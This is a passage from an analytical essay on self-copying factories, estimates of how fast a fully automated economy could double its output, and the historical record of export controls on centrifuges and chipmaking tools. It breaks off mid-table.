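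Prusa Research, a Czech company that sells printers descended from the RepRap, has run a farm of its own machines to print plastic parts for new ones. This is a modest form of self-copying, limited to the parts where it is cheapest.

### Motors, valves and a pinch of salt

Ellery's programme, set out in 2016, aims to make the parts that a RepRap cannot, using materials from the Moon. He puts the electric motor first. In his view, lathes, drill presses, pumps, excavators and the moving heads of 3D printers are mostly arrangements of motors, so a system that can print motors can make most of the other machines it needs.

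Ellery and his students built several prototype motors. The first used wires of a nickel-titanium alloy that contract when heated, pulling one after another on a cam to spin a rotor. The printed plastic version failed because its rough layers rubbed against each other. A version in aluminium and steel did turn, with good torque, but only about once a second, since the wires needed time to cool. Cooling would take longer in the vacuum on the Moon. The group dropped a design based on quartz, which is too brittle, and went back to an ordinary motor, whose core is a stack of thin steel layers with insulation between them. It printed the steel layers, but only as a single piece joined by struts, which let stray currents flow through the core and waste energy. Winding the coils and assembling the motor were still separate steps. Ellery expected a lengthy process but saw no fundamental obstacle.

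The electronics were less developed. Ellery proposes using vacuum tubes, the glass valves that came before transistors, and replacing the general-purpose computer with simple circuits that imitate nerve cells. His group built a two-neuron circuit that steered a small robot around obstacles, which shows that very simple hardware can control a machine, but they had not yet printed such circuits. As of that paper, the programme had promising components for phase C and a chemical plan for phase D, but no system that copied itself.

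Ellery's lunar factory would need chlorine to make silicone insulation for motor wires and sodium to grow quartz for sensors. Both elements are scarce on the Moon, so he would ship them from Earth as salt. The factory recycles them, so it mainly needs an initial stock rather than a steady supply, but each new factory needs its own stock. Ellery presents this as an advantage because whoever sends the salt can stop the factories from multiplying out of control. As a second safeguard, he suggests keeping the deep drilling for nickel, cobalt and tungsten under central remote supervision.

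This vitamin was chosen for control and would have almost no downside for its designers. It works only because freight to the Moon is expensive and easy to watch. On Earth, salt is among the easiest substances to obtain, so refusing to sell it could not hold a factory back. The safeguard also needs the owner's cooperation. Ellery himself mentions a way to process silica without the imported sodium, and an owner who wanted independence would look for a way to avoid importing chlorine too.

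A more recent design has a less optimistic growth forecast. *Design and Optimization of a Self-Expanding Lunar Factory* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, describes a starting factory that weighs about 8.9 tonnes, less than a tenth of the NASA seed. In simulation, the factory tripled its mass in five years and made 85 per cent of its new components from lunar material. But growth was linear, not exponential, because power and processing capacity could not keep up with the machinery they served.

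When shipments from Earth in the simulation rose from 500 to 2,500 kilograms a year, the factory's growth rose from about 25 to 44 tonnes. Unexpectedly, the share of its components made from lunar material also rose, from 58 to 71 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the shipments relieved bottlenecks and let the local machines produce more. If so, a design's closure ratio can change with its supplies, and an embargo would do more damage than the missing tonnage implies, because it would also reduce what the factory could make for itself. This is one student's model and has not been tested on hardware, but it does include power and processing limits over time, whereas the NASA team assumed in its growth table that every seed would reproduce on schedule.

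### Factories in which robots build robots

Commercial factories addressed part of the problem by reducing the number of workers they needed. The NASA team's appendix describes a system at Ingersoll-Rand, an American machinery maker, in which one computer ran six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Three operators and a supervisor ran it on each shift, while the same output would have taken about 30 manually operated machines and 30 operators. Japan's industry ministry studied an "unmanned" factory with a crew of ten in place of about 750 workers, and one of its stated aims was a system capable of "self-reproduction". In 1977 the ministry began a seven-year programme worth 12 billion yen, then about $57 million, to develop the technology.

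In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka where robots would make other robots and people would do only minor machine operation and administration. FANUC expected the plant to produce about $70 million of output in its first year with 100 staff. Within five years it hoped for $300 million a year with 200 staff, perhaps using some of the robots the plant had built. The team was more impressed by this example than by any other, and called such a plant "a giant first step" towards a self-reproducing machine system.

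Those are a company's plans for output, and they measure how little labour the plant would use, not how much of a robot it would make. FANUC could have reached the same sales by buying in every motor, bearing and chip and having its robots bolt them together, which would be phase A. The team said the plant could copy itself only when it could make all the machines and components it consisted of.

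The same caution applies to any robot maker that puts its own robots on its production line. A demonstration shows that a robot can do a particular task, such as fitting a joint, under the conditions of that day, while an output figure shows how many robots the factory can deliver with the help of its people and suppliers. Neither shows how many hours the robots worked without help, what share of the assembly they did, or which parts came from outside suppliers. Judging how close a company is to self-copying industry requires all three.

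Even so, robots that only assemble other robots could matter a great deal. The Replicating Systems Concepts Team expected a feedback loop in which robots make robots cheaper, cheaper robots are put to more uses, and the extra demand pays for further automation. This would reduce the industry's need for human workers, but not necessarily for imported parts. An embargoed country could therefore have almost unlimited factory labour but still lack chips.

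### Two systems that already do it

Living cells are the clearest proof that matter can copy itself from simple ingredients. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can grow in water that contains little more than sugar and mineral salts, from which it makes all its own proteins, membranes and genes. It divides in about an hour and needs no supplied parts or outside direction, so it passes a microscopic equivalent of phase D.

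Cells achieve full closure by using few kinds of parts. They build nearly all their working machinery from the same 20 kinds of amino acid, and the parts come together by drifting in water. This supports Ellery's argument that closure depends on reducing the variety of materials and processes. Biology shows that full closure is possible for a system that makes cells, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to make steel beams, electric motors or leading-edge chips, because no cell makes any of them and parts drifting in water would not assemble into a blast furnace.

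The world economy shows that self-replication is possible at the right scale and with the right products. It starts from ore and ends with chip plants, so it passes phase D with the help of human workers. For this reason, the Replicating Systems Concepts Team called the industrial societies "symbiotic man-machine replicating systems". Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued that some finite set of machines can make all the parts in existing machinery, because there are finitely many kinds of part, and a finite number of machines can perform the operations needed to make them.

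The reasoning is correct, but a finite self-sufficient set could still be very large. The proof would hold even if the smallest such set were all of present-day industry, including its thousands of specialised suppliers and the workers who know how to run each plant. A country under embargo controls only a fraction of that industry, and the proof does not show that this fraction would be enough.

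## How fast could a fully automated industry double?

The world economy takes decades to double its output. The 1980 NASA team assumed a speed at which its lunar factory would copy itself, but economists can estimate how fast ordinary industry on Earth could copy itself, because governments record what each industry buys, what equipment it owns and how fast that equipment wears out.

The estimates all assume that machines can already do every production job that people now do. No such machines exist, and the estimates don't include a date for their arrival. A doubling time of one year therefore applies only to an economy that is already automated and running at full speed.

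### From one good to two

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it makes. It is easy to work out for an economy with a single good. If a dollar's worth of machines makes a dollars' worth of new machines each year, and a fraction d of all machines wears out, the growth rate is

g = a − d

and the doubling time is about 0.69 / g.

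US figures give a rough estimate of the doubling time. In 2017 the country produced about $19.5 trillion of goods and services. Binder's essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) puts its productive capital at about $34 trillion, including roads and water systems, so each dollar of capital supported about 57 cents of output a year. If 6 per cent of the capital wears out annually, an economy that consumed nothing and needed no workers would grow at 0.57 − 0.06 = 0.51 a year and double in about 1.4 years. These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.5 raises output by 65 per cent over a year. The actual US economy grows by about 2 per cent a year.

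This calculation treats all output as interchangeable, as if a dollar of haircuts could become a dollar of lathes. A better one has to track which goods are used to make which others.

Suppose an economy has only steelworks and workshops. Each machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a workshop makes two new machines a year, each containing 5 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. With 100 machines, the economy grows fastest if 50 are in steelworks and 50 in workshops. The workshops then make 100 machines a year from 500 tonnes of steel, which is what the steelworks produce. Ten machines wear out, so the growth rate is 0.9 a year and the economy doubles in about nine months.

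Now suppose the economy starts with 80 machines in the steelworks and 20 in the workshops, and the owner cannot move them. The workshops can make only 40 machines a year, and most of the steelworks stand idle. The owner's best plan is to put every new machine into the workshops until both have the same number, which takes about eight months. The economy then has 149 machines, compared with 187 if it had started balanced. From then on, both economies grow at 0.9 a year, so the bad start sets this one back about three months without changing its long-run growth rate.

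### The same sum for 398 industries

Real economies have many thousands of such links. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis, which records them in tables of what every industry buys from every other. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used these tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The US Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis builds the tables from the answers. The work takes years, so the latest set covers 2017.

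With such tables, the two-industry sum becomes an equation:

x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry in dollars. A holds the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. K holds the equipment and buildings it needs per dollar of yearly output, D holds the share of them it must replace each year, and g is the growth rate. The left side is everything the economy makes, and the right side splits it between making other products, replacing worn-out capital and adding new capital, with nothing left for consumers or foreign buyers.

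Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem. For a given set of tables, only one growth rate goes with a mix of outputs in which every industry produces a positive amount, and no other mix can sustain faster growth. In the economy of steelworks and workshops, the steel line of the equation requires 5 tonnes of steel per new machine. The machine line is

x<sub>m</sub> = (g + 0.1) × (0.5·x<sub>m</sub> + 0.1·x<sub>s</sub>)

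where x<sub>m</sub> is the yearly output of machines and x<sub>s</sub> that of steel. Putting 5·x<sub>m</sub> in place of x<sub>s</sub> leaves 1 = g + 0.1, so g is 0.9, as before.

The equation has no imports. It assumes full closure, meaning that the economy can make every good in the tables for itself in any quantity. It also works with averages, since the tables group many products under one heading. A heading such as machinery can hide a machine that only one firm in the world knows how to make, and the growth rate cannot show whether such items would hold up growth.

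### Robots, fuel and waiting time

Binder applied the equation to 398 US industries, keeping the production methods of 2017 and changing only who does the work. In May 2026 he made his cost figures for robots and computing more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately. His estimate starts with free labour and then adds costs one at a time. The table gives the resulting annual growth rates for three ways of running the equipment.

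| Costs included so far | Today's working hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing replace workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to deliver and build | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

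Under emergency hours, plants run around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance and tool changes. The theoretical maximum is running every hour of the week. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between these two levels, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but machines would still need to cool. If none of the output is consumed, that puts the growth rate between 0.59 and 0.95 a year and the doubling time between 1.2 years and nine months.

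Robots and computing are the smallest of these costs. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to make. If it replaces labour at $30 an hour and works nearly all the time, it produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. It also needs computing power, and Binder uses the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much would match a human brain. On that estimate, one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could replace more than a hundred workers.

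Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so this is the least certain number in the calculation. Binder tests it by making both robots and computing ten times as expensive. At emergency hours, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. His later article for a general audience calls the effect of a tenfold increase insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with a two-fifths fall in the growth rate. Doubling every 18 months is still extremely fast, so the basic result holds, but computing costs a hundred times higher might change it.

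Fuel limits growth more than ore does. As the economy grows, miners have to use poorer deposits, but Binder estimates that this would cut the growth rate by only about 0.02 for metals and other minerals. The capital for an economy four times as large, however, would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Coal would last, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. If the economy runs on electricity, he finds a growth rate of 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or 0.50 with nuclear power, at the costs forecast for 2030.

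Those rates are well below the 0.70 that Binder carries forward in the table, although he presents the doubled cost of mining and fuel as a stand-in for the switch to clean energy. If construction delays cut the solar rate by the same proportion as the headline rate, it would be about 0.38, and the doubling time would be about 1.8 years. Four hours of battery storage would also not power a grid through the night. In a later article, Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy "closer to two years than one", which is the better figure for an economy that does not grow by burning fossil fuels.

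Construction delays matter much more in a fast-growing economy. At 5 per cent interest, a factory that takes two years to build costs about 10 per cent more than one that appears at once. In an economy that doubles in ten months, everything invested in the factory could have more than doubled during the same wait. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because a builder commits materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so Binder's delays are fairly cautious.

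The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a formula for how delays affect growth. If all new capital takes L years to come into use, growth must satisfy g = a·e<sup>−gL</sup>, where a is the growth rate without delay. With a at 0.8 and a delay of one year, g is about 0.49. If capital became ten times as productive, so that a was 8, g would rise only to about 1.6. Delays therefore have little effect when growth is already slow, but they limit how much an economy can gain from better machines.

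The last row of the table allows for consumption. Binder uses a standard model in which a planner weighs pleasure now against more pleasure later and invests enough to grow at a little over half the maximum rate. At emergency hours, the economy then doubles in about 2.2 years. Growth also depends on whether people want the extra capacity, which can't be predicted from the tables. A country that would rather have bigger houses and longer holidays than more steelworks would grow more slowly.

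Other writers who assume full automation have also estimated a doubling time of about a year. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached that figure by two rough methods in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion. Binder cites their note along with work by the economist Robin Hanson and the research group Epoch AI. The agreement is some evidence for the figure, but the estimates are not independent. They all assume full automation, which is the step most in doubt, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts. Binder's calculation is the most useful because anyone can change an input and see how the result changes. His appendix repeats it for other rich countries, using less detailed tables, and finds similar rates.

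### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can grow at the maximum rate only if it has the right mix of industries, and no country has that mix today. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of US output but would make up about 17 per cent in the fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from about 5 to nearly 20 per cent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent.

Binder modelled the changeover using a simplified economy of 71 industries. Each year, a planner chooses what to build without letting people's consumption fall below its present level. The planner does best by expanding the industries that make capital goods first and final production later, just as the steelworks owner put every new machine into the workshops. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so far below what growth requires. Electricity takes longest to double because the industry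 is already large and power stations need a lot of capital per unit of output.

For that reason Binder uses energy output to measure the whole economy. At emergency hours and with no construction delays, energy output first doubles in 2.4 years. With a half-year delay and half of all output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. In most plausible combinations, the first doubling takes four to five years, but a 30 per cent saving rate and a one-year delay stretch it to almost seven. Binder expects the number of robots to grow from near zero to tens of millions in the first few years. Tearing down surplus shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

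So an export control that has to protect a five-year lead is safer than a one-year doubling time suggests. If the rival automated everything on the day the control began, its energy supply would have doubled about once by the time the control expired. But energy is a poor guide to some threats, because replacing a missing machine takes skilled labour and machine tools, which grow fastest, not twice as much electricity. Countries also start with different mixes of industry. China already makes far more steel and machinery for its size than the United States does, so it would probably have to rearrange its industry less. Binder could not find Chinese tables detailed enough to test this.

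He also solved a simpler version, in which investors divert a fixed share of national output into a separate robot industry that reinvests everything it makes. If they divert 13 per cent, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert 0.1 per cent, it doubles in about twelve. Because the robot industry grows exponentially, cutting a rival's investment more than a hundredfold would delay the doubling by only about seven years. The calculation assumes that the robot industry can make or buy everything it needs, which supply controls are meant to prevent.

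### Old recipes and disposable machines

The 2017 production methods suit an economy in which workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. An automated economy would face the opposite conditions, and the third part of Binder's series works out how much it would gain from changing its methods without inventing anything new. He considers several changes:

- It could do without whatever exists only to serve human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Binder is most confident of this saving.
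- It could bring average factories closer to the best ones. The most productive tenth of plants in a typical industry make roughly 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap.
- It could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years spends most of its life as a negligible part of the total stock, so the extra durability is wasted.
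- It could use more labour and less equipment, since robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the wage.

Removing the human facilities alone brings the growth rate to 0.88 a year, after delays. Adding the other changes brings it to between 1.28 and 1.41.

Binder's most surprising result, drawn from older tables, is that the maximum growth rate of the US economy with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, American firms replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital behind each tonne of product. If labour cost next to nothing, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment would be a better investment than a modern one. When his model can use the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and the other savings are applied as well, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a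 year. Only 97 of the 398 industries are similar enough across the decades to compare, and for many of those he has to use inflation-adjusted dollar values instead of tonnes. A more cautious version, using only goods measured in physical units and removing only human facilities, gives 1.12.

His central estimate for these improved methods is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay and builds as fast as the fastest projects on record. He also did not recalculate the effect of running out of fuel, which his next essay shows can be large.

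### How long a solar panel takes to repay its energy

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to produce the energy used in making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. The growth rate of an economy powered by such panels cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, even if nothing else limits growth, because the panels could not supply the energy to build more panels any faster.

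The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this test to today's industries. With the human facilities removed, and before allowing for delays, an economy on the present fuel mix could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year. If it replaced fossil fuels with electricity from large solar farms of the current type, it could grow at only 0.48 a year, doubling in about 1.4 years. Electricity generation would then take 1.6 years to recover what went into it, far longer than any other industry listed. The switch would remove most of the speed gained by eliminating offices and cabs. Present solar technology is therefore one of the strongest physical reasons to doubt doubling times of a few months.

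Binder argues that engineers could design solar power for fast copying. Today's panels last 25 years or more, and most of their weight is there to make them durable. He describes a solar film about as thin as the plastic sheeting farmers lay over soil, held down with steel staples and designed to work for one year. Batteries made mainly from iron ore would store energy for the night. He calculates that this system, sending its power 1,000 kilometres, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Including the energy needed to build the factories and the time materials spend in processing, he puts the fastest possible doubling time at about 16 days. With a twelve-day delay at every step of the supply chain, it would still be about a month or less.

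The calculation shows that energy need not limit an economy to yearly doubling, but not that an economy could double in a month. Binder says that robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains and more advanced processes, which may be harder to speed up. He finds that even if energy were free, the growth rate with present methods would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5. The solar design also relies on parts that are unproven in this use. Its light-absorbing material is not yet in mass production, and laboratories have run its battery catalyst for hundreds of hours, not for a year. Binder used an AI model, Claude, to help develop the design and size many of the factories, so engineers who build such things need to check the bills of materials.

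Living things set a looser limit. Davidson and Hadshar used fruit flies and rats as a rough ceiling on how fast a physical industry could eventually copy itself. Both are far more intricate than a gearbox and reproduce within weeks or months. But a rat's food already contains amino acids and vitamins its body cannot make, so the rat is closer to von Neumann's machine in a sea of parts than to a factory that starts from ore. Binder considers algae and certain bacteria that live on sunlight, some of which double every couple of hours. They come much nearer to full closure, but they cannot generate electricity, send energy over long distances or form large, strong structures.

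### Why most economists expect less

Economists' forecasts are far lower. Binder says most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. He criticises a widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate, which predicts a gain of about 1 per cent over ten years, for in effect assuming that AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. In his view, a low forecast amounts to a prediction that full automation will not happen. He concedes that the prediction may be right but calls it "a claim about technology rather than economics."

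History gives the low forecasts some support. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, points out that US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for more than a century. Electricity, industrial chemistry and the computer all arrived in that time, and none of them is easy to spot in the growth data. Binder would reply that each of these technologies took over some tasks and left the rest to people, so the number of workers still limited the number of useful factories.

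Economies have escaped a limit of that kind before. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on the Industrial Revolution, describes how steam freed economies from their dependence on land around 1800, after which growth took off. The essay argues that AI probably won't do the same soon, because labour has many more uses than farmland and its share of income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s.

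Economic theory is more favourable to fast growth than the forecasts are, if machines can fully replace workers. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* found that a wide range of standard growth models predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour. Open Philanthropy is now Coefficient Giving, where Binder works. The economists Trammell and Korinek write that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines, even if people still did all the research. This matters for Binder's argument, which, unlike many older arguments for explosive growth, does not depend on AI having new ideas.

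*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, disputes the theory itself, objecting to projections based on models in which output rises in proportion to capital forever, with no diminishing returns. The one-good formula is such a model. Binder's tables use measured quantities instead of a single assumed number, but they also assume that doubling the inputs doubles the output, and he relaxes this assumption mainly for mining and fuel. The think tank's author still expects a step-change in the pace of progress, but differs from the theorists of explosive growth "by orders of magnitude" on the forecast.

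The most developed objection concerns tasks that machines cannot do. In a preliminary draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measure the sources of past US growth and find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to fast-improving machines. For the same reason, the tasks still left to people increasingly hold back the whole economy, like weak links in a chain, and Jones and Tonetti conclude that this restrains the growth explosion.

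Binder replies that if people must still do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, that takes a little over five years, and he expects AI to have automated the last task by then. This calculation depends on the freed workers being able to do the remaining task. Twenty times as many people can quickly learn to load lorries, but training twenty times as many to polish the mirrors of a chip-making machine would take far longer.

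The two sides also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti study growth in the value of everything the economy produces, including the work of doctors, lawyers and babysitters. Binder counts physical output, and argues that none of those jobs affects how fast a machine industry can copy itself. He could be right about steel and robots even if national income grew much more slowly. Supply controls depend more on physical production, where the objection matters only if some task between the ore and the finished machine still requires people. Even a limit at 20 times today's output would offer little reassurance to a government trying to keep a chip lead, since an economy that size would have enormous resources to spend on making its own chips.

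Slow adoption is another reason to expect slower growth, because factories that could automate often wait years to do so. Binder says that this would delay an industrial explosion without stopping it, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That may be fair for forecasting, but those years matter for a five-year export control, because a slow start in the rival's factories could be enough for the control to succeed.

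Licensing rules that only delay construction cannot stop an automated industry from growing. The summary of Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, says that output would still double yearly under heavy regulation. His delay table gives this claim some support. If the average wait were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the growth rate at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and output would double in about 18 months. By the simple delay formula, even a ten-year wait for every piece of new capital would leave growth at about 0.16 a year, which doubles output about every four years. A ban or a cap on total capacity could stop growth if it applied everywhere, but Binder doubts that governments would keep to one while their rivals grew.

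A forum user who shared the same interview, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood." Binder's rates describe what existing production methods would allow if machines did all the work and the owners chose to reinvest. They don't include the probability that AI will become capable of doing all the work, or that owners will reinvest most of what they make. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of full automation this century can accept every figure in his tables and still expect an ordinary export control to outlast its purpose.

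## How long have supply controls held against states that wanted the technology?

Every country that a supplier has cut off so far has had to rebuild the missing supply with human engineers and workers. This has taken from a few years to more than two decades, and some countries never succeeded. These times are the baseline for judging what self-copying factories might change.

Three cases have enough history to be useful: uranium enrichment, chip-making machines and the rare-earth metals in strong magnets. The United States and its allies withheld enrichment and chip-making equipment from other states. China withheld rare earths from Japan, the United States and Europe, so the last case shows how rich countries with strong engineering industries cope when another country controls a key supply.

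### Centrifuges and the states that wanted them

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, typically to 3 to 5 per cent for power reactors and usually to over 90 per cent for weapons, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Most enrichment plants today use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the uranium-235 from the rest. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so a country can build one openly and decide later whether to use it for weapons.

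India's nuclear test in 1974 prompted the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. The group extended the rules to general-purpose industrial equipment in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had managed to buy. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all member states to adopt their own export controls.

By then centrifuge technology had already spread. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, traces its history in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). The US government published the basic information around 1960, then tried to make it secret worldwide, and within a decade nine countries had successful programmes. Kemp counts 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 14 of which developed machines good enough for weapons without foreign help. On average, a programme took 25 months, give or take 11, to develop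 a basic machine ready for mass production. The slowest, Australia's, took almost six years with a very small team. Kemp concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every state could now develop the basic centrifuge without foreign help.

The 25-month average measures how hard the machine was to develop, which is not the same as how long a control lasts. Most of the programmes date from the 1960s and 1970s, many from before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed, and countries such as Britain, France and Japan already had strong engineering industries. The count also stops before anyone had built a full plant. States that sought centrifuges from the mid-1970s, with suppliers on guard, took much longer:

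| State | Centrifuge work began | What came of it | Rough interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Mid-1970s | Made weapon-grade uranium by the mid-1980s | 10 years |
| Brazil | 1979 | Announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium | 8 years |
| Iran | 1985 | Announced its first enriched uranium in 2006 | 21 years |
| North Korea | Probably the 1990s | Showed a plant to visiting American scientists in 2010 | 10 years or more |
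| Iraq | 1980s | War and inspections ended the programme in 1991 | Never succeeded |
| Libya | Early 1980s | Gave up the programme in 2003 | Never succeeded |

The dates mark different achievements, so the intervals are only roughly comparable.

Kemp blames some of the delay on bad purchases. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, stole centrifuge designs in 1975 and later sold them to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The drawings were incomplete and described a centrifuge much harder to build than the basic design, and Kemp thinks they probably slowed Pakistan down. Intelligence agencies were also watching Khan, so buying from him exposed his customers. Export controls still deserve some credit for the delay, because they are one reason these countries bought from a smuggler instead of a legal seller.

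Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He said Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions.

Outside pressure rarely ended a nuclear programme built on domestic expertise. Other governments discovered Pakistan's and Iran's efforts early and obstructed their purchases, which delayed both programmes but reversed neither. Syria's programme ended after Israel bombed a reactor in 2007, because Syria had depended on North Korea for it and could not rebuild it alone. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, by contrast, Iraq began developing centrifuges at home.

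Iran built a large enrichment industry despite decades of controls. Strikes in June 2025 knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at three sites, according to a think tank's estimate in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had probably survived. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026. Three months into that war, The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026) reported that the UN's nuclear inspectors had made no major changes to their assessment and were still asking Iran to account for the uranium.

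Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, count 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, of which only 10 went on to acquire them. Their count covers plutonium as well as enriched uranium. Japan, for example, runs a plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel under international inspection, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The other 21 countries were not held back by a lack of equipment. Kemp argues that most of them valued their economic and security ties more than a weapon, and that many came to see doing without one as part of responsible conduct.

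### Does 3D printing loosen nuclear controls?

If states could 3D print the parts that exporters refuse to sell them, the refusal would achieve little. Volpe and Kroenig (2015) argued in *3-D Printing the Bomb?* that the technology could make it easier for states to build nuclear weapons and harder for others to detect and stop them.

Other specialists agreed that the technology mattered but were more cautious about what it could do. Nelson (2015), in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*, agreed that it was changing proliferation, but described the article as sounding an alarm. A post on the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's PRIF Blog noted that nobody could print an entire centrifuge or the core of a weapon, which contains fissile material and explosives. It still recommended watching the technology closely, and linked to a 2016 report that China had printed a prototype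 section of a reactor pressure vessel. Volpe later co-chaired a workshop in Berlin on how to govern the technology. Its summary, the Stanley Foundation's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018), warned that the flexibility that attracts manufacturers could also help people evade export controls.

A 3D printer can produce the shape of a part, but its owner still needs the right material, a way to tell whether the part is good enough, and people who know how it fits into a working system. If Kemp is right that the basic centrifuge has long been within reach of most states, printing also weakens a control that was already weak. Printing could matter more for advanced equipment that few countries can make, but this can't be tested against the historical record, because most centrifuge programmes began decades before industrial metal printers were common.

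### What China could make seven years after the chip controls began

According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), Washington began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling its EUV machines to China. ASML says it has never sold one there. In 2019 the United States barred American companies from supplying the Chinese electronics firm Huawei without a licence, and in 2022 it imposed much broader controls on chip technology. The restrictions also came to cover some of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and print coarser patterns.

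China responded in 2019 by recruiting chip specialists from abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Reuters' sources described a secret project in Shenzhen that drew on recently retired ASML engineers, with Huawei coordinating thousands of people at companies and state institutes. In early 2025 the team completed a prototype that generates EUV light. It fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is the size of a bus. The prototype had not produced a working chip by December 2025.

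The prototype still depended on foreign suppliers, using parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from Japan. Its biggest weakness was the optics, because the team could not obtain mirrors like those the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML, which each take months to produce. The sources also said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers.

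A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source in October 2026 and claimed that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese. The figure is weak evidence of independence from foreign suppliers unless the company also reveals what the other 10 per cent is. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reported that the source's power and long-term stability were still major engineering problems. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

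China is further along with DUV. In July 2026, the Straits Times article *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the silicon. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Chipmakers can use immersion machines to make more advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, though the extra steps add cost. But the Chinese machines needed further testing and were far from matching those of ASML, which first sold immersion machines about twenty years earlier.

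James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares those five machines a year with ASML's 130. He adds that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American firm KLA in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add material on a chip. KLA is a modest benchmark because it is better known for inspection equipment, but the comparison suggests that China has replaced some foreign tools much faster than others.

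Forecasts for EUV vary widely, partly because they refer to different milestones:

| Who | Milestone | Date |
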